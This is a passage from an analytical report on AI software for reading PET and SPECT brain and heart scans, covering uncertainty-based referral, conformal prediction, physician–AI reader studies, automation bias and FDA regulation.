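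At these rates, the networks would make about 20 errors in 1,000 scans. The system would refer 43 scans, including 18 of the errors, and would miss the other two errors among the remaining 957. The model's answers on the referred scans would be right only slightly more than half the time, so the physician should give them little weight. If the physician read 80 percent of the referred scans correctly, about nine errors would remain among them, and the total would fall from about 20 to about 11.

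Some of these scans have no clear answer. Budenkotte and colleagues cite estimates that 5 to 10 percent of DAT-SPECT scans are inconclusive even to experts. Unlike the model, a physician can report that a scan is inconclusive and recommend another. In an earlier study cited in the same paper, patients with inconclusive scans had a second scan after 22 months on average. The second scan was clearly normal in about 70 percent of patients and showed clear progression in about 20 percent. The normal results suggest that head movement had spoiled those patients' first scans.

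The system's flags only partly matched the readers' disagreements. The readers had given conflicting answers on 38 of the test scans, and the system flagged 15 of these and treated the other 23 as certain. It agreed with the final label on at least 22 of those 23, but agreement with a label the readers disputed is weak evidence that the system was right.

### The same system on other cameras

Budenkotte and colleagues also ran the system, without retraining, on scans from a newer camera at their hospital and from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), a research cohort. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

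| | Same source as training | New camera | PPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 490 | 640 | 645 |
| Errors before referral | 10 | 38 | 13 |
| Scans flagged | 21 (4.3%) | 25 (3.9%) | 42 (6.5%) |
| Errors among flagged scans | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| Errors that pass unseen | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Error rate among decided scans | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

On the new camera, about 28 errors per 1,000 scans would go undetected instead of two. Referrals would fall only from 43 to 39, so a hospital that monitored only referrals would not notice the problem.

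Of the 38 errors, 37 were reduced scans that the networks classified as normal. The new camera's images have about 50 percent more contrast between the striatum and its surroundings, which probably made a weakened signal look healthy by the standards of the old cameras. If a new camera moves scans well past the boundary the networks have learned, the sensitive and specific groups can both give the same wrong answer.

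The researchers deliberately made this test hard by leaving out two standard image corrections, which made the new scans less like the old ones. They note that adjusting new images to resemble the training images could improve the results. The PPMI test was easier in one respect, because it compared Parkinson's patients with healthy volunteers.

### Training on the readers' disagreements

Kucerenko and colleagues used the same three collections to test whether training a network on physicians' disagreements would make its output reflect uncertainty better. The three readers had disagreed on 83 of the 1,740 Hamburg scans. Majority labels hide these disagreements, so the researchers tried two alternatives. With random votes, the label was the answer of one reader, chosen at random each time the scan was used in training, so the label of a disputed scan changed during training. With average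 votes, the label was the share of readers who had called the scan reduced (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1).

The researchers then measured what share of scans each network had to set aside to reach 98 percent balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the rest. On Hamburg test scans, the share was 2.8 percent with majority labels, 1.9 percent with random votes and 1.2 percent with average votes. Of every 1,000 scans, a physician would therefore have to read 12 instead of 28. Accuracy across all scans did not fall.

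The scores also became more informative. With average votes, the band that held the most doubtful 5 percent of scans narrowed considerably, to between 0.244 and 0.870. Bands chosen on Hamburg scans also transferred better. On the new camera, the network trained on majority labels set aside about 50 percent more scans than intended, while the one trained on random votes came closest to the target.

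These gains are modest. Average votes were significantly better than majority labels only on the PPMI scans, as judged by a summary measure of accuracy on the decided scans. The method also needs at least two careful readings of every training scan. This is practical for DAT-SPECT, which a physician can read in a few seconds, but less practical for scans that take longer.

### Conformal prediction

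Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the sets will include the correct one. A hospital first runs the model on n patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each patient, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high value marks a bad miss. It sorts the values from lowest to highest and, for a target of 90 percent, takes as its cutoff the value at position

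k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

With 99 patients, this is the 90th value. If that value is 0.6, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 40 percent. A patient with an 80 percent probability of Alzheimer's disease gets a single answer. A patient with a 55 percent probability gets both "Alzheimer's" and "not Alzheimer's," and the hospital refers the scan. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as the new patients resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

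Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, applied the method to FDG PET. They combined PET with blood measurements to predict which of 27 lung cancer patients would respond to treatment, with a target of 80 percent. Using data from before treatment, the model gave a single answer for 24 patients and was right about 18. The published rates imply that it would also have been right about all three patients it set aside, so abstaining slightly lowered its accuracy. With a blood measurement from the third week of treatment, abstaining raised its accuracy, because it was right about 18 of 23 patients and would have been right about only one of the four it set aside. The groups are too small to show which result is typical.

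Conformal prediction guarantees how often its sets of possible diagnoses include the correct one, but not how often a single answer is correct. When there are two possible diagnoses, a set that lists both is always correct, so every error falls on a patient who got a single answer. If a model meets a 90 percent target and refers 20 of every 100 patients, up to 10 of the remaining 80 can get a wrong answer, which is an error rate of 12.5 percent. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) advises against using the method for selective classification and argues that it has little practical value when there are only a few possible diagnoses.

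The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used conformal methods to put ranges around forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers and memory scores. Standard methods fell short of their target for high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 checks. In ADNI, for example, ranges meant to contain the true value for 90 percent of patients did so for only 83 percent of those with more severe impairment. Setting a separate cutoff for each subgroup can correct this if each has enough patients. With a 95 percent target, ranges from separate cutoffs contained the true value for only 58 percent of people with two copies of APOE ε4. Zhong and colleagues met the target for nearly every subgroup by pooling more data and keeping each range at least as wide as the one for the whole population.

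Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem for small hospitals in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*. The guarantee averages over all the groups of patients a hospital might have used to set the cutoff, but each hospital has only one such group. With 20 patients and a 90 percent target, about 7 percent of hospitals would set a cutoff that achieved less than 80 percent.

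### Learned deferral

The methods so far consider only the model's doubt. Learned deferral also takes into account how well the physician is likely to do. In the version that Mou and colleagues describe, the ideal rule is to refer a scan if

probability that the physician is right ≥ probability of the model's most likely diagnosis

Suppose the model gives its preferred diagnosis a 70 percent probability on each of two scans. If physicians are right about 85 percent of scans like the first and 60 percent of scans like the second, the rule refers only the first. To learn which scans to refer, the system needs physicians' readings of the training scans as well as the correct diagnoses.

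There seems to be no example of learned deferral from nuclear medicine yet. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes its study of 324 chest X-rays as the first to test learned deferral on medical images with real physicians' readings. The classic form was 92.0 percent accurate, no better than the AI alone. A version that could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's output was 97.5 percent accurate and referred 38 percent of cases.

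That result may not carry over to a particular radiologist, because the researchers had to merge the readings of up to ten radiologists into one average reader. The best version also decided whom to ask using only the AI's output and the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart, without using the image. It may therefore mainly have learned which reader was better at which finding. There would be fewer such differences to learn in a task with a single yes-or-no question, such as reading DAT-SPECT scans.

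A physician's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the radiologists' specificity was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Their own system adjusts for such changes by tracking whether the expert's recent answers were correct, and it outperformed standard learned deferral in tests with simulated experts. Tracking recent answers this way could not work for MCI, because outcomes are not known for years.

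### Why early Alzheimer's disease is harder

The 99.8 percent accuracy in Hamburg measures agreement with physicians who looked at the same kind of image. DAT-SPECT suits this comparison because the signal is usually either clearly normal or clearly reduced. For mild cognitive impairment, the task is to predict what will happen over the next several years, and two patients with nearly identical scans can have different outcomes. A model may be right to flag both scans as uncertain, but a physician who looks at the same images cannot tell them apart either, so referral helps only if it leads to new evidence, such as a careful history or a blood test for p-tau217.

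Training a model on physicians' disagreements would not solve this problem, because physicians can all agree that sugar uptake is slightly low and still be wrong about whether the patient will develop dementia.

Amyloid PET is a better candidate for selective classification. *Estimation of brain amyloid accumulation using deep learning* reports six errors in 400 test scans. Four were close to the cutoff between positive and negative, so a simple rule could have referred them to a physician. A check of image quality might have caught the other two, one of which showed patient movement and the other abnormally low activity.

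### What referral can miss

A model can give a confident diagnosis even when the patient's disease was absent from its training data. The network of Etminani and colleagues, for example, classified frontotemporal dementia scans as Alzheimer's disease or "healthy." Methods that flag scans near the boundary between diagnoses may miss such a patient. *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* (2018), which deals with progression from MCI to Alzheimer's disease, uses a separate "credibility" score that is low when a patient fits none of the available diagnoses well. This score could help, but some frontotemporal scans resemble Alzheimer's scans closely enough to receive a high one.

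Other reasons for doubt do not appear in the image. Bupropion can lower the DAT-SPECT signal, but a network given only the scan has no information about the patient's medication. A hospital should therefore also refer a scan to a physician if the patient takes a drug that can affect it, MRI shows a stroke or the symptoms are unusual, regardless of the model's confidence.

A physician who reads only the 43 flagged scans in every 1,000 sees few clear examples of healthy or diseased brains to compare them with. Their sense of what is normal may shift, especially after a change of camera, even if they lose no skill through lack of practice.

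Having physicians read a random sample of the unflagged scans, without the model's answers, would help with this and also reveal errors the system had missed. At the error rate on familiar scans, a sample of 100 would have about a 19 percent chance of containing an error. On the new camera, it would contain about three errors on average and at least one 95 percent of the time, so it would probably have exposed the problem that the number of referrals did not reveal.

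Physicians have little reason to skip the unflagged DAT-SPECT scans. At ten seconds each, a physician could look at all 957 in under three hours, not counting report writing. The flags are more useful for showing which scans need a longer look, as Budenkotte and colleagues propose. They have not yet tested in a prospective study whether this improves diagnosis.

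## How physicians perform when they read with the software

In reader studies, physicians usually do better with a model than without one, especially if they have little experience. There is much less evidence that a physician and a model together do better than the model alone. Hospitals that keep a physician in charge assume both. When researchers deliberately showed physicians wrong outputs, many accepted them.

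### StateViewer and the tripled odds

The best-known gain in brain PET comes from StateViewer, a Mayo Clinic program that Barnard, Botha and colleagues (2025) describe in *An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework*. They used FDG PET scans of 3,671 people who were either unimpaired or diagnosed with one of nine neurodegenerative syndromes within 2.5 years of the scan.

Unlike the networks in earlier sections, StateViewer uses a modified form of k-nearest neighbours, according to Halamka and Cerrato in *Deciphering the Puzzle of Dementia*. The method finds the earlier patients whose scans most resemble the new patient's. In its simplest version, if seven of the ten most similar patients had Lewy body dementia, the new patient would get a 70 percent probability of it. A physician who doubts the answer can look at the similar patients it was based on, which is more useful than the diffuse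 saliency map from the 2018 study. *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, a 2025 review, adds that the program can offer up to three diagnoses, depending on the thresholds the user sets.

StateViewer alone had a sensitivity of 89 percent and an AUC of 0.93 across the nine syndromes. Barnard and colleagues also validated it on ADNI, which has no groups for most of these syndromes.

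The test with clinicians was narrower, covering only the distinction between Lewy body dementia and posterior cortical atrophy, a syndrome that usually results from Alzheimer's disease and begins with trouble seeing or locating things. Both lower sugar uptake at the back of the brain. Mayo Clinic chose the pair because they are hard to tell apart by eye, which made them a good showcase for the software. Clinicians who used StateViewer had 3.3 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with those using the standard workflow. *Mayo Clinic AI Tool Allows Rapid, Precise Identification of 9 Types* (Halsey, 2025) reports that StateViewer users also read nearly twice as fast.

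Multiplying the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.3 raises accuracy by a smaller factor. A clinician who is right 70 percent of the time has odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying these by 3.3 gives an accuracy of about 89 percent. Yet Mayo Clinic said in its 2024 announcement that the program had tripled diagnostic accuracy, and in a 2025 news release it promised up to three times greater accuracy. Tripling is impossible with only two diagnoses to choose from, because guessing is right half the time. The estimate is also imprecise. Barnard and colleagues give it as 3.3 ± 1.1, and if the 1.1 is a standard error, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.3, which would put the same clinician's accuracy anywhere from 80 to 94 percent.

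The reference standard was the patient's diagnosed syndrome. Mayo says it had confirmed the diagnoses in its database through extensive evaluations, including long-term research and autopsy studies. But a syndrome is a pattern of symptoms, so naming it correctly does not establish which proteins are in the brain. Mayo's accounts also differ on who the readers were. The 2024 announcement calls them expert neurologists, while Halamka and Cerrato call them radiologists. The difference matters because the value of an aid depends heavily on its users' skill.

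Halamka and Cerrato report an AUC of 0.84 for the standard approach, 0.92 for StateViewer and 0.94 for the two combined. If 0.92 is the program's own score, the clinicians added 0.02. David Jones, who leads the project, told AARP in *AI That Reads PET Scans Can Distinguish Dementia Types* that the tool and the clinician perform best together, and the 2025 review reaches the same conclusion. The result is encouraging but rests on one retrospective test of one difficult distinction. Andrew Budson, a neurologist at the VA Boston Healthcare System who was not involved, told AARP that the program could help with less common dementias but was "not a game changer," because doctors now prefer specific biomarkers where they exist.

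### What 720 heart readings show

In *Explainable Deep Learning Improves Physician Interpretation of Myocardial Perfusion Imaging*, Miller, Kuronuma and colleagues (2022) had three physicians read perfusion SPECT scans of 240 patients from two sites that had supplied no training data. Half the patients had a seriously narrowed coronary artery on angiography. The physicians had each patient's history, stress test results and the usual measurements. They read each scan first without the model, then again with the model's probability and two maps showing which heart regions contributed to it.

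The physicians' AUC rose from 0.747 to 0.779. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between physicians as well as patients, gave a similar gain, from 0.740 to 0.769 (p = 0.019). Only one of the three physicians improved significantly, from 0.756 to 0.805. The other two, one with two years of experience and one with more than 20, each gained about 0.02.

The averages don't show that many ratings changed in the wrong direction. The physicians rated each scan on a five-point scale from normal to definitely abnormal, and the researchers published every change. Of the 720 readings, 192 changed, two-thirds of them towards the correct answer and one-third away from it.

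Some of these moves were only from "normal" to "probably normal." In the table, calculated here from the published counts, "probably abnormal" and "definitely abnormal" count as positive and all other ratings count as negative.

| | Without the model | With the model | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of patients with narrowed arteries | 248 of 360 correct (69%) | 263 of 360 correct (73%) | 20 | 5 |
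| Readings of patients without | 227 of 360 correct (63%) | 246 of 360 correct (68%) | 33 | 14 |

The physicians therefore corrected nearly three errors for each new one they made. Some changes in both directions would probably have happened without the model, because physicians often change their minds when they reread a scan. The study had no group that read the scans twice without it, so the model's contribution is uncertain.

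The model alone had an AUC of 0.793, slightly higher than the assisted physicians' 0.779, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). The physicians had the patients' histories as well as the model's output, but there is no sign that they improved on the model's performance.

The same group then used the model's predictions to adjust total perfusion deficit, a measurement that physicians already use. It combines how large an area has reduced blood flow with how severe the reduction is. Miller, Kavanagh and colleagues (2025) tested the adjusted measurement in 555 patients in *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Perfusion Scoring Improves the Diagnostic Accuracy of Myocardial Perfusion Imaging*. The AUC was 0.737 for the ordinary measurement, 0.795 for the model and 0.837 for the two combined. At a threshold of 5 percent, sensitivity rose from 72 to 79 percent and specificity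 from 62 to 70 percent.

The patients in the two studies differed, so the AUCs are not directly comparable. But the formula clearly improved on the model, and the physicians in the 2022 study did not. A formula gives the model the same weight every time, whereas physicians decide case by case whether to trust it. The comparison used only software-calculated scores, so it doesn't show how physicians would read with the new measurement.

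### Less experienced readers gain the most

In most other studies, readers with more room for improvement gained more. In *FDG PET in the differential diagnosis of degenerative parkinsonian disorders* (2022), non-experts classified 61 percent of patients correctly by eye, 75 percent when they also saw maps of unusually low uptake, and 82 percent when maps of unusually high uptake were added. The maps came from ordinary statistical comparison, without deep learning, so a department may be able to get much of the benefit from software it already has.

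*[18F]PSMA-1007 PET/CT-based radiomics may help enhance the interpretation of bone focal uptakes* (2025) tested a model on prostate cancer scans with suspicious spots in the bones. Two less experienced readers, whose accuracies without the model were 84 and 54 percent, improved significantly with its help, but the experts did not. A Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), found the same pattern in mammography. Senior residents' accuracy rose from 76 to 80 percent, while consultants' rose from 82 to 84 percent, which could be chance.

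Specialists can also gain if the task is hard for them. Rudolph and colleagues (2024) gave seven readers software that measures the volume of brain regions on MRI, and the readers' AUC for Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.80 to 0.93. The two neuroradiologists, the most specialised readers in the group, also correctly diagnosed frontotemporal dementia more often with the software.

Software has less room to improve amyloid PET readings because physicians already agree on most scans. In *Prognostic value of Amyloid PET in Real-World Amnestic MCI* (2026), two specialists read 145 scans with and without assistance. One changed nine readings and the other seven, and their kappa rose from 0.88 to 0.90. *Quantification Supports Amyloid PET Visual Assessment of Challenging Cases* (2025), a European study of 101 scans, deliberately included many difficult ones. Its five readers' kappa rose from 0.65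 to 0.74 after they saw the measured amount of amyloid, but the increase was not statistically significant. They found the overall Centiloid value helpful in 70 percent of readings and the regional z-scores helpful in 49 percent.

Better agreement among readers is weaker evidence than better accuracy, because five readers who see the same number from the software will tend to agree with it, and therefore with each other, whether or not it is right.

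### What happens when the software is wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers have to show physicians outputs that the researchers know are wrong. No one seems to have done this with PET or SPECT. A 2024 review of software for prostate scans, *A Systematic Review on Artificial Intelligence Evaluating Metastatic Prostatic Cancer*, listed AI's influence on physicians' decisions among the questions still to be studied. The best evidence on automation bias comes from other kinds of imaging.

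*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
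|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table only compares readings with correct and incorrect suggestions. It includes no unaided readings, so it does not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Real software is also usually wrong less often than the suggestions in this study, which were wrong 12 times in 40.

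Radiologists' overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. With the accuracies in the table, inexperienced radiologists would rate 74 percent of mammograms correctly if one suggestion in ten were wrong, but only 62 percent if three in ten were. For very experienced radiologists, the figures would be 79 and 71 percent. Inexperienced readers therefore depend more on the model's accuracy, and they are also less likely to notice when it declines.

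A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did compare reading with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the software had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers, though with so few readings, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced group.

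These results create a problem for software like StateViewer, which Mayo hopes to offer to clinics without specialists. Clinicians there have the most to gain from the software but would also be the least able to catch its mistakes. The scanners and patients at clinics far from Mayo are also the most likely to differ from those in the training data.

### Loss of skill

A physician who relies on software for long enough may read less well without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for precancerous growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI for some examinations, and compared only the examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations before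 the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

The researchers did not assign centres or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Colonoscopy also differs from reading a scan because the doctor has to steer the camera and search a moving image. No comparable study of PET or SPECT exists, and any loss there may differ in size.

The possibility still matters, because a department most needs unaided skill when the software fails. After the camera change in Hamburg, for example, the networks classified dozens of reduced DAT-SPECT scans as normal, and a physician who had stopped judging the images independently would have been less likely to object. Trainees who learn with the software from the start may never develop independent judgement.

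A department can check for a decline in physicians' unaided accuracy by periodically having them read old scans with known diagnoses without the software. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 scans in each period. That is practical for DAT-SPECT scans, which take seconds to read, but demanding for FDG PET. Regular unaided reading would also give physicians practice.

### When physician and model make the same mistakes

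Even an alert, skilled physician can correct a model only where the two make different mistakes. In the published results of Etminani and colleagues, a network that sorted FDG PET scans into four diagnoses misclassified 13 of 73 scans. The physicians' consensus was also wrong on 11 of those 13, and on six of the 11 it gave the same wrong diagnosis as the network.

If the network and the physicians had made their mistakes independently, the physicians would have been wrong on only about six of the 13 scans. The large overlap suggests that some scans do not look like the disease the patient was diagnosed with. Five of the 13 were from patients with MCI due to Alzheimer's disease, and the physicians missed all five. The clinical diagnosis may also have been wrong for some of the 13, especially where the network and the physicians gave the same answer.

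If the consensus readers had supervised the network, they could have corrected at most two of its errors, raising the total from 60 correct scans to 62. But they could also have overturned its correct answers on about 20 scans that the consensus did not classify correctly. Overruling the network at every disagreement would have lowered accuracy from 82 to 57 percent. Readers who corrected both errors would still have had to overturn fewer than one in ten of those correct answers to improve accuracy.

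In general, review improves a model's accuracy only if

share of errors corrected × error rate > share of correct answers overturned × (1 − error rate)

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a physician who corrects 40 percent of its errors and overturns 5 percent of its correct answers makes the results slightly worse. In every 100 scans, the physician corrects an average of 4 errors and introduces 4.5. Physicians have to be more selective about overruling a more accurate model, because it makes fewer errors to correct and gives more correct answers that they could overturn.

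The physicians' readings can still help. The consensus disagreed with the network on seven of the 13 scans that the network got wrong. It was also wrong on five of those seven, so discussing the image would not have settled the diagnosis, but the disagreement could have prompted an amyloid test. The other six scans are more dangerous because the network and the consensus gave the same wrong diagnosis, and their agreement would be reassuring.

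The physicians in that test also lacked the patients' histories, with which they would probably have made fewer mistakes, and different ones.

### The case for letting the model read alone

If a model is more accurate than the physicians who supervise it, their corrections may do more harm than good. Human review would then offer reassurance but make patients' diagnoses worse. Research on people working with AI gives this argument considerable support.

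Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which include diagnosis. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

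A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore advice, while people who are worse at it than their adviser cannot. If so, physicians would probably contribute least in the comparisons where the networks beat them by 20 points or more.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested physicians on written cases. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 76 percent, those who could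 not scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored about 90 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. In *Beyond Assistance*, Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) similarly propose giving physicians and AI separate roles instead of having both work on the same judgement. One could complete the first stage of the work and hand over to the other, or they could divide the cases, with the AI handling some alone and physicians the rest.

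Reviewing every scan also takes time that physicians could spend on difficult cases or with patients. If they agree with the software almost every time, their attention will probably drift, and the hospital will be paying for a review that is mostly a formality.

### Why the averages do not settle it

The experiments that favour the model mostly use the kinds of cases it trained on. Hospitals also see patients with diseases the model has no category for, unusual medication or scans from a new camera, and the model can fail completely on these cases. Suppose that on ordinary scans a model is right 95 percent of the time and a physician using it is right 93 percent of the time, while on unusual scans the model is always wrong and the physician is right half the time. Involving the physician then improves overall accuracy if more than about 4 percent of scans are unusual. In a memory clinic,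 a program limited to Alzheimer's disease, MCI and "healthy" would be given scans of patients with other diseases far more often than that.

The break-even figure depends heavily on the physician's willingness to disagree with the software. If automation bias reduced the physician's success on unusual scans from 50 to 10 percent, the break-even would rise to about 17 percent. A hospital therefore needs evidence that its physicians catch rare failures before it can use those failures to justify human review. It can test this by inserting a few wrong outputs into practice sessions on old scans. Local testing and phantom scans may detect a fault that affects every patient, such as one caused by a change of camera, more reliably than physicians who see one case at a time.

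The meta-analysis is a limited guide to scan reading because it covers many tasks outside medicine and its benchmark is whichever of the human or the AI performed better, which a hospital may not know in advance. StateViewer may be an exception to the average, and in the heart study the physicians performed almost as well as the model. Physicians in the language-model study had little preparation for using the tool, and Miller and colleagues deliberately did not tell their physicians how much weight to give the software. Physicians who regularly learned which of their corrections had been right might become better at choosing when to intervene, though for MCI that feedback would take years.

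A different display could also help. A list of similar patients gives a physician specific cases to dispute, and an adjusted perfusion measurement fits into a judgement cardiologists already know how to make. But a convincing explanation can also make physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues did not test which parts of their display helped, so their results do not show whether adding the maps was better than showing the probability alone.

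These replies justify keeping physicians involved where they have information that the model lacks, but offer much less justification for having a physician reread the same image and approve the model's answer.

### Who should look first

When a physician and the software both read a scan, the hospital has to decide whether the physician commits to an opinion before or after seeing the software's output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

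In the heart SPECT and dementia MRI studies, readers interpreted the scans before seeing the software's output, and their accuracy improved. Showing the output from the start has had mixed results. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no gain in how consistently radiologists scored the same scans (a kappa of 0.58 with AI and 0.57 without). Residents and less experienced readers tended to change their scores. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the order caused the different results.

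For FDG PET in a patient with suspected dementia, the evidence favours having the physician read the scan first, with the history and MRI, and record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer. What the physician adds comes mostly from outside the image, and seeing "Alzheimer's disease, 80 percent" first could discourage them from looking for other diagnoses. Visual reading is already the first step in the European guideline. If the physician and the model disagree, the physician should report both answers and recommend a test that could decide between them, such as one for amyloid. A less experienced physician should also show the case to a senior colleague, since the mammography and aneurysm experiments suggest that less experienced readers defer to the software too easily.

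The same order suits heart perfusion SPECT, where the physician also considers the stress test and symptoms. A combined measurement may eventually work better here than asking the physician to weigh a separate prediction.

Amyloid PET and DAT-SPECT are different because most scans have an obvious answer, and the software's output mainly reproduces what a trained physician can see. Recording a full opinion before seeing the output would add little on a clear scan. A physician can look at the image and the measurement together and take a second, independent look at anything borderline. After a change of scanner or software, though, physicians should go back to reading the scan before seeing the output until the department has checked that the output is still right.

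Physicians have the weakest grounds for correcting a model's score when predicting which patients with MCI will develop dementia, because the scan may contain only part of the information needed. If a model has predicted well in patients like the hospital's own, the physician should report its probability unchanged beside a separate reading. The neurologist can then combine the two with the memory tests and blood results, keeping in mind that the probability and the reading come from the same scan and are not independent evidence.

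## Who is responsible for a reading, and what the rules require

A physician normally signs the report, whether or not software reads the scan first. American and European rules rely on that physician to catch the software's mistakes, although physicians often missed them in experiments that used deliberately wrong outputs. European Union law sets conditions for effective oversight, but they do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. In the United States, the FDA examines the software much more closely than physicians' supervision of it.

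### How the FDA classes imaging software

In the United States, a program that analyses scans to help with diagnosis is a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, but not software that processes or analyses medical images, as AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* explains. The FDA classes each program by what its developer says it is for:

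| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Image management and processing | Displays, cleans up or measures images |
| Triage | Alerts staff to scans that may be urgent |
| Detection | Marks places that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious finding that the physician has picked out |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks suspicious findings and scores them |

Most such programs reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If no comparable product exists, the developer can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to create a new category.

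The PET programs that the FDA cleared in 2026 are mostly intended for modest tasks. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (Innolitics, 2026), a consultancy's list of 86 AI devices authorised from April to June, includes SubtleHD-PET, which removes noise from images, and Neurophet SCALE PET, which measures uptake in the brain. In August the agency cleared NeuroQuant PET, also as image-processing software, according to a copy of the clearance letter published by Innolitics (2026). A network that labels a scan "Alzheimer's disease," as the 2018 network did, goes beyond measurement, so its developer would probably need a different regulatory category and stronger evidence.

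The FDA does not seem to allow any program to issue a diagnosis from PET or SPECT scans without a physician. American rules do not forbid such autonomous diagnosis in principle. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a clinician interpreting them.

The FDA does not accept that a supervising physician makes its own review unnecessary. Harrison.ai had petitioned the agency to exempt some triage, detection and diagnosis software from review before sale, arguing partly that radiologists would readily notice any change that made the software less safe. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, it may not be clear whether the output was right until it has already led to a misdiagnosis. For example, it may take a biopsy to show whether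 an alarm on a mammogram was false. For a patient with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), it may take years to learn whether the output was right.

A program can also change after a hospital has bought it. The FDA can approve planned updates in advance, and Innolitics lists SubtleHD-PET among the products with such a plan. For one category of measurement software, the FDA's Federal Register order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires developers to publish a version history and explain how they will tell users about changes. Without that information, a physician could not know that earlier experience with a program no longer applies.

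### A cleared product: Neurophet SCALE PET

The FDA cleared version 2.0 of Neurophet SCALE PET on 15 May 2026. The program combines a patient's PET scan with an MRI, outlines the brain regions, divides the uptake in each by the uptake in a reference region and, for amyloid scans, converts the result to Centiloids. It is authorised to help clinicians with the "assessment and quantification of pathologies from PET scans of the human brain," and a trained physician must review the results.

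Neurophet's summary for the FDA describes these tests, among others:

| Comparison | Scans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions against outlines drawn by experts | 64 MRI scans | Average overlap of 0.80 in the cortex and 0.85 in deeper structures (1 is perfect) |
| Uptake ratios against the program's earlier version | 74 FDG and 74 amyloid scans | Correlation of at least 0.94 for FDG and 0.99 for amyloid |
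| Centiloid values against another Neurophet product | Number not given | 95 percent within 10 Centiloids |
| Positive or negative against experts' visual readings | 176 amyloid scans | Kappa of 0.82 |

The tests support the claim that the program measures consistently. But the second and third compare it with the company's own products, so they would not reveal an error that the products share. Nobody compared the FDG measurements with a diagnosis. The summary also describes no test in which physicians read scans with and without the program, so it offers no direct evidence that the program improves their readings.

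If half of the 176 amyloid scans were positive, a kappa of 0.82 would mean that the program and the experts disagreed on about 16 of them. The summary does not show whether the program called too many scans positive or too few. The program's cutoff was 30 Centiloids, which is within the range of 10 to 40 that Bronte and colleagues call inconclusive. A physician should therefore treat a result of 32 as borderline, even though the program classifies it as positive.

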